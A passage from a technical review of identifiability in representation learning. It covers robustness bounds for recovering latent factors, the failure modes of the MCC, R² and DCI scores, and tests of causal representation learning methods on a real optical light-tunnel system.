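Buchholz and Schölkopf assume exact knowledge of the distribution of observations and of the surface on which the pictures lie, so they do not address finite samples. This assumption matters a great deal when there are more pixels than factors, because a theorem of John Nash shows that local isometries can come arbitrarily close to any such surface. If the learner knows the surface only approximately, a version of the third premise returns and the result may become brittle again. They suggest penalising higher derivatives, which would exclude the tightly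 crumpled surfaces used in Nash's theorem.

### Tolerating a bounded disagreement

Nelson and colleagues also rely on preserving distances but place the condition mainly on the trained model. For statistical near-identifiability, any two minimisers f_θ and f_θ′ need to match only within a tolerance ε, again after some permitted transformation h:

‖f_θ − h ∘ f_θ′‖ ≤ ε.

The norm is the largest distance over all observations, ignoring a set of probability zero. Structural near-identifiability is defined in the same way, but with the true factors in place of one of the encoders. If, up to a rigid motion, every encoder is within ε of the true factors, then any two encoders are within 2ε of each other.

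Their main theorem covers a network that consists of an encoder and a decoder. Suppose all the best networks compute the same function from input to output. An autoencoder trained with squared error, for example, should output the average of the pictures compatible with its input. The theorem limits how much the encoders can differ when the decoder's *distortion bound* is 1 + L, which means that for nearby latent points z and z′,

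‖z − z′‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖z − z′‖.

To compare two trained networks, the proof goes from the first latent space to the shared output through one decoder, and back to the second latent space through the inverse of the other. Each step changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the whole map changes them by at most (1 + L)². By a theorem on near-isometries, such a map stays close to a rigid motion. The encoders therefore agree up to a rigid motion and an error of at most

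ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the latent space and c_D depends only on its dimension D. The proof also requires a smooth, injective decoder and a convex set of latent points.

The bound shows that agreement is robust to small distortions, but it is only useful when they are extremely small. In three dimensions c_D is about 18.8, so a distortion of 1% permits an error of 2.7 diameters, which is no restriction. For ε to be a tenth of the diameter, L must be about 0.000014.

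A test on MNIST digits supports the idea that smaller violations cause smaller errors. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders with two latent coordinates and varied how far the decoder's activation functions could depart from linearity. As the measured distortion fell, so did the average disagreement between each pair's latent coordinates after the best rigid alignment. However, the decoders with the least distortion also reconstructed the digits less accurately.

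The remaining rotation still mixes the coordinates. A second theorem bounds the error after post-processing each representation to remove this rotation. Whitening first makes the coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance, and linear ICA then looks for the rotation that makes them as non-Gaussian as possible. If the error was ε before these steps, it is at most Kε + K′ε² afterwards, up to the order and sign of the coordinates. The theorem assumes that ICA converges to a well-defined optimum.

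Recovering the true factors requires that the process that generated the data also satisfy a distortion bound, that the factors be independent and non-Gaussian, and that the autoencoder reconstruct perfectly. The proof is almost the same as before, with the inverse of the true mixing function replacing the second encoder.

### A square that moves and grows

Nelson and colleagues illustrate distance preservation with a white square on a black background. Its centre has horizontal position p, and its sides have length 2r. Moving it to the right by a small amount t turns a strip of width t and height 2r white on the right and an equal strip black on the left. The changed area is 4rt, wherever the square was. (Their paper gives half this area, but the conclusion is the same.)

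The usual distance between two pictures is the square root of their summed squared differences, here √(4rt). Doubling the shift therefore multiplies the distance by only √2, so for perfectly sharp edges the map from position to picture is not a local isometry. The remedy is to blur the edges slightly, with a Gaussian of standard deviation s. For shifts much smaller than s, the distance is then close to

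t √(2r/(√π s)).

This is proportional to the shift and independent of p. If only the position varies, the map is a local isometry up to a constant scale.

The size can also vary. When the square grows, both vertical edges move outwards, while in a shift one moves outwards and the other inwards. The two edges' contributions to the inner product of these changes cancel, so growing and shifting change the picture in perpendicular directions. Once the size coordinate is rescaled, the picture changes equally fast in both directions, at a speed proportional to √r.

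Large squares therefore change faster than small ones. The speed doubles as r goes from 0.1 to 0.4, so even with the best overall scale, distances are wrong by a factor of up to √2, or about 1.41. For this distortion, the bound on ε is at least 2.5 times the diameter of the latent space, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee even though the example satisfies its condition on the mixing function. The smallest size must also be above zero, because the speed falls to zero as the square shrinks to a point.

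### Trained models, image sets and cells

The experimental results are better than the bounds suggest. Nelson and colleagues compared separately trained models by finding the best map from one representation to the other. The table gives the average remaining distance as a fraction of the latent diameter. "Matching" only reorders coordinates and flips signs. For the ICA column, they applied ICA to each model separately before matching.

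| Pair of models | Matching | Rigid map | Linear map | ICA, then matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language models) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifiers) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. Without comparing the two models, ICA achieved 25% to 59% of the best rigid map's improvement.

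The pattern fits the theory only partly. For language models, an exact theorem predicts agreement up to a linear map, yet the error under a linear map is 0.131. For masked autoencoders, the theory predicts approximate agreement up to a rigid map, but the error under a linear map is less than half the error under a rigid map. The comparison measured the errors on the same data it used to fit the maps, so they may be somewhat too low. The diameter is the distance between the two points farthest apart, so a given error looks small relative to it.

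To test recovery of true factors, they applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders on four image sets. The next table gives *modularity*, the degree to which each coordinate carries information about only one factor. The last three rows show methods designed for disentanglement.

| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
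| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| BioAE | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

ICA raised modularity sharply on the three rendered datasets, which suggests that the autoencoders had already found the factors but mixed them roughly linearly. On MPI3D, the only dataset of real photographs, ICA raised modularity by only 0.02, and three other methods scored higher. Nelson and colleagues do not isolate the reason. The mixing may be further from an isometry, and the factors of MPI3D are discretised, which violates the theorem's assumptions. They also used the true factors to choose the amount of weight decay, so the scores show what the method can achieve when labels are available for tuning.

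Their last experiment uses microscope images of cells. Images from different laboratory plates differ for technical reasons, and these differences, known as batch effects, can hide the biological effect of switching off a gene. They trained classifiers on representations from OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder, to distinguish treated cells from controls, and held out some plates for testing. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random treated sample above a random control, so guessing gives 0.5.

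For the gene EIF3H, the score rose from 0.682 to 0.724 with whitening, and to 0.749 with whitening and ICA. For PLK1, the same steps raised it only from 0.803 to 0.811 and then to 0.815. The average gain over the six genes was 0.042, about two thirds of it from whitening. A random rotation after whitening did worse than ICA for every gene, so the choice of axes mattered. The classifier used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so work better when single coordinates carry useful information.

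This is good evidence that the method helps on new plates, but only indirect evidence that it recovers the biological factors, because nobody knows the true factors. A masked autoencoder cannot reconstruct its hidden inputs perfectly, so the theorem on recovering true factors does not strictly apply.

### Nearly equal predictions from different representations

The definitions of Nelson and colleagues allow some error in the representation but still assume that training reaches an exact minimum. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, ask what happens just above the minimum. They study models that give label y the probability

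p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where f(x) represents the input and g(y) is a vector for the label. This is the family of classifiers and language models covered by the linear result of Roeder and co-authors, which needs exactly equal probabilities and vectors that span the whole space.

That result can fail when the models' probabilities differ even slightly, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For any positive tolerance, Nielsen and colleagues construct two models whose KL divergence is below the tolerance but whose representations are not linearly related. They do this by rearranging the labels, and a small case is easy to calculate.

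In one example, a model places the vectors for five equally likely labels, numbered 0 to 4, in order at the corners of a regular pentagon, at distance ρ from the centre. Each input has a representation of length 1 that points towards its own label's vector. A second model uses the same pentagon but places the labels in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2, so no two labels that were adjacent in the first model are adjacent in the second. Both models give the correct label the same high probability, and their predictions differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong labels. That remainder approaches zero as ρ grows.

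| Distance ρ | KL divergence | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 22 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 45 |
| 30 | 0.00000007 | 67 |

The representations do not change with ρ. Each coordinate of the first representation has exactly zero correlation with every linear combination of the second's coordinates, although both representations separate the same five groups of inputs.

As a corollary, if each input in a data set has only one label, two models can both have a cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues found that some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 had substantially dissimilar representations despite performing similarly well, apparently for a similar reason. In synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations, so the worst case need not be typical.

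The last column of the table suggests a remedy, which is to compare models by their *logits*, the scores f(x) · g(y) that a model converts to probabilities. The logit distance is the square root of the expected squared difference between two models' logits. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small logit distance does imply similar representations. The average correlation between the best-matched linear combinations of the two representations is at least 1 minus a constant times the squared logit distance. The constant is large if the first model's logits hardly vary in some direction.

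A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if every probability stays above some floor τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 possible tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. For a divergence of 0.001, the upper bound on the squared logit distance is therefore at least 23,000.

The choice of loss therefore matters when one network learns to imitate another. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained to match the teacher's logits had representations closer to the teacher's, up to a linear map, than students trained with the usual KL loss. On a set of images with labelled attributes, some attributes could be decoded linearly from the logit students' representations but not from the KL students'. These results concern agreement with another model, so if the teacher's representation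 mixes the true factors, a student that matches it will mix them too.

### Noise that depends on the factors

Another common assumption is that parts of an observation are independent once the factors are known. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when this assumption fails. Its example is a chest X-ray whose latent factor is the state of a patient's lung cancer. How deeply the patient breathes in affects many regions of the image and may also depend on the disease. Two regions can therefore remain dependent even when the disease state is fixed.

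Earlier proofs divide the observation into three blocks, x_a, x_b and x_c, and build a linear operator from their joint distribution. If the blocks are independent given the factors z, the operator's eigenvalues are the values of p(x_b | z), which label the different states of z. Any remaining dependence between the blocks changes the operator. Li and colleagues show that this change moves the eigenvalues by at most κP, where P bounds the size of the change and κ measures how strongly the operators can magnify an error.

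Their first theorem claims exact recovery, up to an invertible smooth map, if P is small compared with the gaps between eigenvalues. The idea resembles rounding, where an error of less than half a unit does not change the nearest whole number. The second theorem drops the condition on the gaps and bounds the recovery error by

(κP + κ̂P̂)/c,

where κ̂ and P̂ are the same quantities for the learned model and c measures how strongly a change in z affects the distribution of x_b.

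The first theorem is hard to apply to continuous factors. If z varies over a connected range and p(x_b | z) changes continuously with it, the eigenvalues fill an interval without gaps, so the theorem's condition fails for every positive P. Discrete states can have separated eigenvalues, but the theorem also assumes a differentiable map between true and learned factors. The second theorem is more relevant to continuous factors. It is a robustness result in the sense defined above if the learned model also has a small P̂.

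On synthetic data, Li and colleagues' proposed estimator scored higher than five earlier methods in both settings. A method that assumes conditional independence did much worse on the data for the first theorem. The proposed estimator had an advantage because it was built for the process that generated the data, so these results are weak evidence about other kinds of dependence.

### What carries over to paired views

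None of these results covers inexact pairs. Nielsen and colleagues study losses slightly above the minimum, which addresses part of the gap between theory and training, but they do not study the effect of sample size. The other theorems assume exact knowledge of the data distribution. The distance-based results require a connected or convex latent space, so they do not cover discrete factors.

The brittleness argument of Buchholz and Schölkopf does not apply directly to the multi-view Theorem 3.2 either, because its second premise fails. The theorem already allows every smooth invertible mixing function and relies on the pairs for identification. A short calculation, not taken from a published paper, shows that one half of the theorem's conclusion is robust.

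Take two views that share content c exactly and have styles that are independent given c. Write g₁ and g₂ for the two encoders' outputs, and let a(c) be the average of g₂ for a given c. Given c, the outputs are independent, so replacing g₂ by its average cannot increase the expected distance to g₁:

E‖g₁ − a(c)‖ ≤ E‖g₁ − g₂‖.

The average of g₁ for a given c lies, on average, no further from a(c) than g₁ does. By the triangle inequality,

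E‖g₁ − E[g₁ | c]‖ ≤ 2E‖g₁ − g₂‖.

The left side measures how much the output varies with style when the content is fixed. The alignment term is never larger than the whole loss, so if an encoder has a population loss of 0.01, style changes its output by at most 0.02 on average.

The inequality also covers inexact pairs if the matching error is independent of the first view's style. In the earlier example with one shared factor, if its values are uniform in both views, encoders that output this factor disagree by 0.06 on average and have no entropy penalty. The minimum loss is therefore at most 0.06, and style changes the output of any minimiser by at most 0.12 on average, compared with 0.25 for a uniform output that depends only on style. The bound is loose, but it shrinks in proportion to the matching error.

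No such bound limits how much content is discarded. The double wrapping of the unit square discards content even though it reaches zero loss on exact pairs, so the error is large without any violation.

Discrete content breaks the continuity in a different way. Suppose a single shared factor has nearly all its probability in seven narrow bands of width w, and the rest between them. For every positive w, the theorem applies, and a minimiser magnifies each band to fill about a seventh of the output range. At w = 0, the bands become seven classes with no variation to magnify, so every minimiser uses style to fill the range instead. If the pairs are inexact, the problem appears before w reaches 0. Once the matching error is about as large as w, magnifying the bands makes the views disagree about as much as using style would.

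## Scores and tests where the true factors are known

Researchers cannot yet use error bounds to predict how well a trained encoder will recover the factors of real images, so the evidence comes from experiments in which they know the factors and score the encoder against them. Each score depends on its own assumptions about the factors and the encoder, so the scores need as much care as the experiments.

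### Three scores and what each one rewards

R² does not depend on which coordinate encodes a factor, so it is suitable for testing a linear guarantee when the regression is linear and a block guarantee when the regression is flexible.

MCC depends on the best one-to-one pairing π of the d factors z_j with coordinates ẑ_π(j):

MCC = max_π (1/d) Σⱼ |corr(z_j, ẑ_π(j))|.

It suits the strictest guarantee, in which each coordinate is a rescaled factor.

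DCI is a family of three scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and researchers often quote only the first. To compute it, they train a predictor for every factor and record how much each prediction relies on each coordinate. Let p_ij be the share of coordinate i's importance that goes to factor j. The coordinate's score is

D_i = 1 + (1/log d) Σⱼ p_ij log p_ij,

which is 1 if the coordinate helps to predict a single factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score averages the D_i, giving more weight to coordinates with more importance.

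*Who Guards the Guardians?* surveys 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA. Of these, 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI.

A small calculation shows how much the scores can differ. It uses four simple encoders and two Gaussian factors, hue and rotation, each with variance 1. Each cell gives the score when the factors are independent, then the score when their correlation is 0.9. The predictors are linear, and R² is the average over both factors.

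| Encoder's outputs | R² | MCC | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue; rotation | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Sum; difference | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.71 → 0.60 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Sum; the same sum again | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.71 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Hue only | 0.50 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 |

The third encoder irreversibly discards the difference between hue and rotation. When the factors are correlated, it still scores 0.95 on R² and 0.97 on MCC, because that difference accounts for little of the variance. The fourth encoder outputs the hue exactly and nothing else. Its DCI falls from 1 to 0 when the factors are correlated, because the hue then also predicts the rotation, although the encoder has not changed.

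### Style that the content predicts

The same problem affects any test of whether an encoder has excluded style. In Yao and colleagues' simulation with dependent factors, even the true content predicted the style factors with R² between 0.32 and 0.71, so a style score of 0.71 does not necessarily mean that the encoder failed to exclude style.

The gain over this baseline is the informative quantity. Suppose the content explains 71% of a style factor's variance, and an encoder outputs the content plus 0.2 times the unexplained part of the style, after both are scaled to variance 1. The R² for style rises from 0.71 to 0.87, while the R² for content falls only from 1 to 0.96. Without the baseline, a reader could not tell whether the 0.87 came from a leak or from the dependence between the factors.

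Dependence between the factors also changed the MCC in this simulation, raising it for one set of views and lowering it for another. For the representation learned from all four views, MCC rose from 0.786 with independent factors to 0.944 with dependent ones. For the second, third and fourth views together, it fell from 0.851 to 0.744. The content factors were recoverable in both cases, so these changes are weak evidence of how well the encoders had learned.

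### How the scores fail

*Who Guards the Guardians?* uses artificial encoders instead of trained ones to isolate such effects. Each representation is a chosen function of the true factors, so a wrong score cannot come from poor training. The study varies the structure of the factors, which may be independent, correlated or tied together by an exact equation. It also varies whether the encoder separates or mixes the factors, how many outputs it has per factor, and whether it spreads one factor over several outputs.

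When exact equations relate the true factors, an encoder can omit some of them without losing information. In an electrical circuit, for example, temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V are four measurable factors, but resistance depends on temperature and V = IR, so only two of the four can vary freely. An encoder that outputs only temperature and current keeps all the information, because resistance and voltage can be calculated from them.

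Correlated factors produce false positives, meaning high scores for encoders that have not separated the factors. If the outputs are z₁ + εz₂ and εz₁ + z₂, and the factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, then for ε between 0 and 1

MCC = (1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With ε = 0.5, MCC is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.99 for factors with a correlation of 0.9, although the encoder mixes them in the same way. The study states that MCC approaches 1 for linear mixtures in general as the correlation approaches 1, but its proof covers only mixtures of this symmetric form. For the sum and difference of the factors, MCC instead falls towards 0.5, so it is safer to conclude that correlation can move MCC in either direction.

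Some scores also stay high when factors are missing. An encoder that keeps only one of ten independent factors has an MCC of 1 if the score averages only over matched pairs. The study proves that DCI tends to 1 in this case, because a factor that no coordinate predicts gets no weight in the average. (The study describes its simulated DCI scores as perfect in one place and as steadily declining in another.) R², by contrast, falls to about 0.1.

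A metric can give a false negative, a low score for an encoder that has recovered the factors, when the encoder spreads a factor over several outputs. For example, an encoder may represent an angle by its sine and cosine, which together determine it. MCC can pair the angle with only one of them, so the score is about 0.85. With ten outputs per factor, the MCC score falls to about 0.65, although the factors remain fully recoverable. DCI instead gives false positives for linear mixtures. Its score rises from about 0.42 with 1.5 outputs per factor to about 0.80 with ten.

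Whether a low score is a false negative depends on the theorem being tested. The study criticises DCI because its score falls almost to zero when an encoder mixes the factors linearly. That score is wrong only if the theorem guarantees recovery up to a linear map, since a theorem that guarantees one factor per coordinate rules out such mixing.

### Why more data does not correct them

The MCC formula above contains only the true correlations and the mixing weight, so it holds even with infinitely many samples. Most of the other failures also persist however many samples are used, so a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading quantity.

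One reported failure may be an exception. The study finds that no score detects a redundancy such as V = IR, where one factor depends on two others jointly. But current and resistance determine voltage exactly, so a flexible enough regression with enough data would predict it with an R² of 1. The failure seems to come from the predictor and the 1,000 samples it was given.

High scores for random representations are a small-sample problem. With n samples and m outputs unrelated to the factors, some outputs will correlate with a factor by chance, and MCC picks out the best matches. When there are many more outputs than factors, the resulting MCC is roughly √(2 log m / n). The study reports an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when m is half of n, although its formula gives 0.48 for that case. It advises against using MCC when m/n exceeds 0.1.

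That ratio is a crude guide, because with 4,096 outputs and 8,192 samples, m is again half of n but the formula gives only about 0.05. A more reliable check, also recommended in the study, is to score a random representation of the same size on the same number of samples and report its score next to the real representation's.

The study does not cover discrete factors or encoders with random outputs. It recommends R² for correlated factors, but correlation can inflate R² when the encoder has lost information, as the copied sum in the earlier table shows.

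### A physical system with five known inputs

Most tests of whether a method recovers the true factors use synthetic data, often generated to meet the method's assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a real optical experiment instead. Causal representation learning (CRL) aims to recover latent factors that may influence one another, and in some cases the causal graph between them.

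The apparatus is a light tunnel in which a source with red, green and blue LEDs shines through two rotating polarisers towards a camera. Other sensors measure the light at three positions, the current the source draws, and the angles of the polarisers. The experimenters set five inputs: the brightness of each colour (R, G and B) and the two polariser angles (θ₁ and θ₂). These inputs are the latent factors, and the pictures and sensor readings are the observations.

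The physics is simple. Until the camera overexposes, pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the LEDs. The polarisers scale the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀,

where β₀ is a small positive constant, because crossed polarisers still let some light through. The overall dimming therefore depends only on the difference between the angles. Reflections from the polariser frames form a ring around the edge of the picture, and the ring reveals the two individual angles. Different inputs therefore give different pictures, as the identifiability theorems require.

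The tunnel is noisy, unlike the mixing functions in those theorems. The LEDs switch on and off 2,000 times a second, and the sensors add their own errors. The polariser angles change the relative strength of these effects at the camera, so a simple additive noise model does not describe them.

Gamella and colleagues therefore repeated each experiment with a deterministic simulator. It computes the sensor readings from physical equations and generates the pictures with a small neural network trained on 108,900 real pictures. If a method succeeds on simulated data but fails on real data, the cause should be something the simulator leaves out.

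The tunnel also avoids two difficulties with image collections. All the readings in one observation come from the same inputs, so different views share exactly the same factor values. None of the factors is categorical, although the LEDs have 256 brightness levels and the angles move in steps of 0.1 degrees. The experimenters also chose the distribution of the inputs to suit each method, so the mixing function was the main part of the process they did not control. The test therefore cannot show whether a method's causal assumptions hold in nature.

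A small network was trained on 5,000 pictures, with the true inputs as labels, to confirm that the pictures contain the factors. It predicted the inputs of 500 other pictures with an R² of 0.976. On the separate data set for the time-series method, R² was 0.914.

### Three methods on real and simulated data

| Method | Extra information it uses | Observations | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
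| Contrastive CRL | One intervention on each factor | 60,000 | MCC 0.285; 7.6 graph errors | MCC 0.891; 2.0 graph errors |
| Multi-view CRL | Four views of the same inputs | 60,000 | Colours recovered, angles not | Much the same |
| CITRIS | A time series with known intervention targets | 100,000 | R² 0.09 for the matching factor | R² 0.12 for the matching factor |

Contrastive CRL, a 2023 method by Simon Buchholz and co-authors, compares ordinary observations with observations made after an intervention on one factor. It assumes that the factors influence one another linearly with Gaussian noise. Gamella and colleagues drew the inputs from such a model and collected 10,000 observations without interventions and 10,000 for each of five interventions. Each intervention shifted the mean of one input.

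On the simulated pictures, the method recovered the factors fairly well and the causal graph with two errors, where a reversed arrow counts as two. On the real pictures, it returned very different graphs from five random starts. The MCC of 0.285 is low even for a representation that mixes the factors, since a random rotation of all five independent factors would typically score around 0.6. Chance correlations don't explain any of these scores, because with five outputs and 6,000 test pictures the noise level is only about 0.02.

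The multi-view method of Yao and colleagues was given four views. The first was the picture, and the second combined the current with the light readings that don't depend on the polariser angles. The third and fourth were the readings of the two angle sensors. The picture depends on all five inputs, so it shares the three colours with the second view, θ₁ with the third and θ₂ with the fourth.

The method predicted the colours consistently, even though the second view breaks one of the method's assumptions, since different colours can give similar readings. In the search over training settings, typical R² values were about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue. Scores for the angles mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.5, although the angles should have been easier, because each angle sensor returns almost exactly the angle. These figures average over the two encoders in a pair, and the picture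 encoder had not learned the angles, though the sensor encoders had.

One set of scores from this search shows how dependence between the factors confuses the measurement. In the colour pair, where the angle θ₂ is style, it reached an average R² of about 0.6 across the two encoders, which is higher than in its own pair, where it is content. The picture encoder cannot score above 1, so the sensor encoder must score at least about 0.2. The sensor view in the colour pair does not depend on θ₂, so the sensor encoder's score must come from dependence between the factors. Predicting θ₂ from the true colours, as Yao and colleagues did in their simulation, would show whether the picture encoder also leaked information about θ₂.

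CITRIS (Lippe et al., 2022) learns from a sequence in which someone intervenes on known factors. In the tunnel's sequence, red and θ₁ wandered at random, green followed red, and blue followed green. The second polariser turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. At each step, one randomly chosen input had a 70% chance of jumping to a new random value.

CITRIS assigns a group of outputs to each factor. Each group should predict its own factor with an R² near 1 and the others with an R² near 0. On real data, the average R² for the matching factor was 0.092, and the highest for a wrong factor was 0.620. On simulated data, the figures were 0.120 and 0.636. The high scores for wrong factors indicate mixing here, because Gamella and colleagues computed them on 1,000 extra observations with independently drawn inputs.

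### Separating the causes of failure

Each failure has three possible explanations: the tunnel violates the method's assumptions, the optimiser stopped short of the minimum, or there was too little data. Gamella and colleagues tried to rule out programming errors by reproducing synthetic experiments from the original papers and consulting the researchers who developed two of the methods. They also searched over training settings for all three methods.

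The evidence for misspecification is strongest for contrastive CRL. With the same number of observations and the same training procedure, the method gave good results on simulated pictures but not on real ones. None of the 54 settings searched had an average score above 0.36 on the real data. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing.

The network trained with labels predicted the factors from noisy pictures with an R² of 0.976, so the method must fail at a noise level that still leaves the factors easy to predict. But the simulator also smooths some fine detail out of the ring, so noise is not the only difference between the two data sets. Adding realistic noise to the simulated pictures in small steps would test directly whether noise causes the failure.

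Even this case does not fully separate misspecification from a lack of data. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the method may lack the statistical power to detect interventions in noisy data, in which case more observations might help. More observations would not help if the noise instead moves the minimum of the population loss to a wrong representation.

The comparison is less informative about multi-view CRL, which failed on the angles in both data sets. Noise cannot be the sole cause, because the simulated pictures have none. The network is not too small either, since the same picture encoder predicted the two angles with an R² of 0.993 when trained with labels. After seeing the results, Gamella and colleagues conjectured that the angles are hard to learn without labels because of how the pictures encode them, while red, green and blue are easy because they have separate colour channels.

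The control with labels supports a stronger conclusion than the paper's. When two views share one factor, the Barlow Twins loss reduces to (1 − C)², where C is the correlation between the two outputs. The picture encoder trained with labels, paired with a good sensor encoder, would have a correlation above 0.99 and a loss close to zero. An encoder that missed the angle must have a much higher loss on new pictures. Training therefore ended far from the population minimum, so misspecification cannot be the whole explanation.

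Gamella and colleagues could have used the training loss to tell whether the optimiser failed or the encoder memorised its training pictures, but they did not. They conclude that misspecification and optimisation probably both contribute, and that they cannot rule out the choice of architecture or the finite sample.

CITRIS is the hardest case to diagnose because it has several modules that interact during training. Doubling the training time, matching the number of outputs to the number of factors, and fixing the assignment of outputs to factors did not improve the results. Gamella and colleagues also left out the step of the original procedure that uses the true factors to select among trained models, because a user with real data would not have those factors. They found no sign in the scores computed during training that this omission caused the failure. They propose a simpler test that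 uses only the three colours.

### Corrections and later benchmarks

Gamella and colleagues have published errata after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multi-view method, and others. The errata clarify that different inputs give different pictures. If the pictures did not determine the angles, failure to recover them would not show a flaw in the method. The errata also correct a false statement about the R² score used for the multi-view method. Readers who expected an R² of zero for style would mistake its dependence on content for a leak of style information into the representation. The corrected paper still concludes that all three methods fail to recover the factors consistently.

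*CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same data set for a different task, predicting how the red LED affects a light sensor, given the green and blue settings, while both polariser angles are hidden. The task starts from named inputs, so it does not test whether a method can discover them from pictures.

Another new benchmark, *CausalVerse* (2025), returns to simulation on a larger scale, with about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames from 24 scenes, including robots and traffic. Users can change the causal structure to satisfy or break a method's assumptions, and can break them one at a time, which is difficult with a physical apparatus. However, a simulator cannot show how a method copes with noise that the simulator's designers did not think to include. The light tunnel is informative mainly when a method fails, because success on such a simple system would not guarantee success on a harder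 one.

### Better than a baseline, far from disentangled

Yao and colleagues' single-factor scores on MPI3D and 3DIdent, mentioned earlier, are DCI scores. The same experiment included Ada-GVAE, an autoencoder for paired images that encourages the two representations to match on the factors that seem unchanged. Both methods had ten outputs.

| DCI disentanglement | MPI3D, complex shapes | 3DIdent |
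|---|---|---|
| Ada-GVAE | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Yao and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The differences are large compared with the reported standard deviations, which are at most 0.04. Yao and colleagues suggest that their method does better because it does not have to reconstruct the images, which is hard when they are complex. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because the networks differed as well as the losses. Yao and colleagues used a ResNet-18 encoder, while Ada-GVAE kept the architecture from its original paper.

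3DIdent has ten factors, so a coordinate that relied equally on five of them would have a DCI score of 1 − log 5/log 10, or 0.30. So would a coordinate with 58% of its importance on one factor and the rest spread evenly over the other nine. Ada-GVAE's score of 0.09 corresponds to relying equally on about eight factors, or to placing 34% of the importance on one factor and spreading the rest evenly. The better method's coordinates may therefore each favour one factor, but they also carry a good deal of information about others.

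A representation that mixes the factors linearly can contain all of them and still have a DCI close to zero. DCI also gives no weight to factors that no coordinate predicts, so a representation can score higher even if some factors are missing. Reporting R² for each factor alongside DCI would distinguish these cases. MPI3D poses a further difficulty because its factors are discretised, and *Who Guards the Guardians?* does not test that case.

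## What a guarantee supports about a trained model

Most people who train an encoder have no true factors to score it against. To claim that its third output is the object's hue, they would have to argue from a theorem:

1. If data meet the theorem's assumptions, every minimiser of the population loss recovers the factors, up to stated ambiguities.
2. These data meet the assumptions.
3. Training reached a minimiser.
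4. This encoder therefore recovers the factors, up to those ambiguities.
5. The third output is the hue.

The last line does not follow from the others. Even the strictest guarantee does not determine the order of the outputs, so someone has to compare them with pictures of known hue to find which one carries hue. A block guarantee does not imply that any single output carries hue, so Theorem 3.2 supports the claim only if hue is the whole block.

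The theorem is the easiest part to check, because checking a proof requires no data. It is worth checking because Theorem 3.2, as stated, fails for blocks of two or more factors.

Establishing that training reached a minimiser is harder. A user can measure how much two encoders disagree on new pairs. By the inequality derived earlier, a small disagreement means that style has little effect on the output, provided that the styles are independent given the content. This check needs no labels, but an encoder with a constant output also passes it. The user therefore also needs evidence about the entropy, which is hard to estimate from a small batch.

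A loss that has stopped falling is not enough either. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite grokking, in which the training loss levels off long before the network finds a solution that generalises. They also cite evidence that models near the optimum can differ qualitatively even when their losses are close.

### Assumptions that observations cannot check

Some assumptions about the data have visible consequences and others have none. The table applies this distinction to Theorem 3.2.

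| Assumption | What observations could reveal |
|---|---|
| Factors with a density and no gaps | Separate clusters of pictures, which suggest a discrete factor |
| Identical shared factors | A loss on new pairs that stays above zero, although poor training has the same effect |
| Known content size | A sharp rise in the loss when the encoder has one output too many |
| Invertible mixing functions | Nothing conclusive. Two scenes that give the same picture look like one scene, and any difference in the other view could be style |
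| Proper map from content to output | Nothing, because the map starts from the unknown content |

In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove that such limits can be fundamental. They study representations learned from hospital records and ask whether comparing hospitals can show that a disease works the same way everywhere. The natural test is whether patients with the same representation have the same outcomes at every hospital.

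A small example, not taken from their paper, shows the difficulty. Half the patients at hospital A and a fifth of those at hospital B are severely ill, and the rest are mildly ill. At both hospitals, 30% of severe patients and 5% of mild ones die. The representation is a single flag for severe illness, which is correct for 80% of patients in each group. Among flagged patients, 80% are severe at A but only 50% at B, so 25% of them die at A and 17.5% at B. The hospitals therefore fail the test, even though patients of the same severity are equally likely to die at either one.

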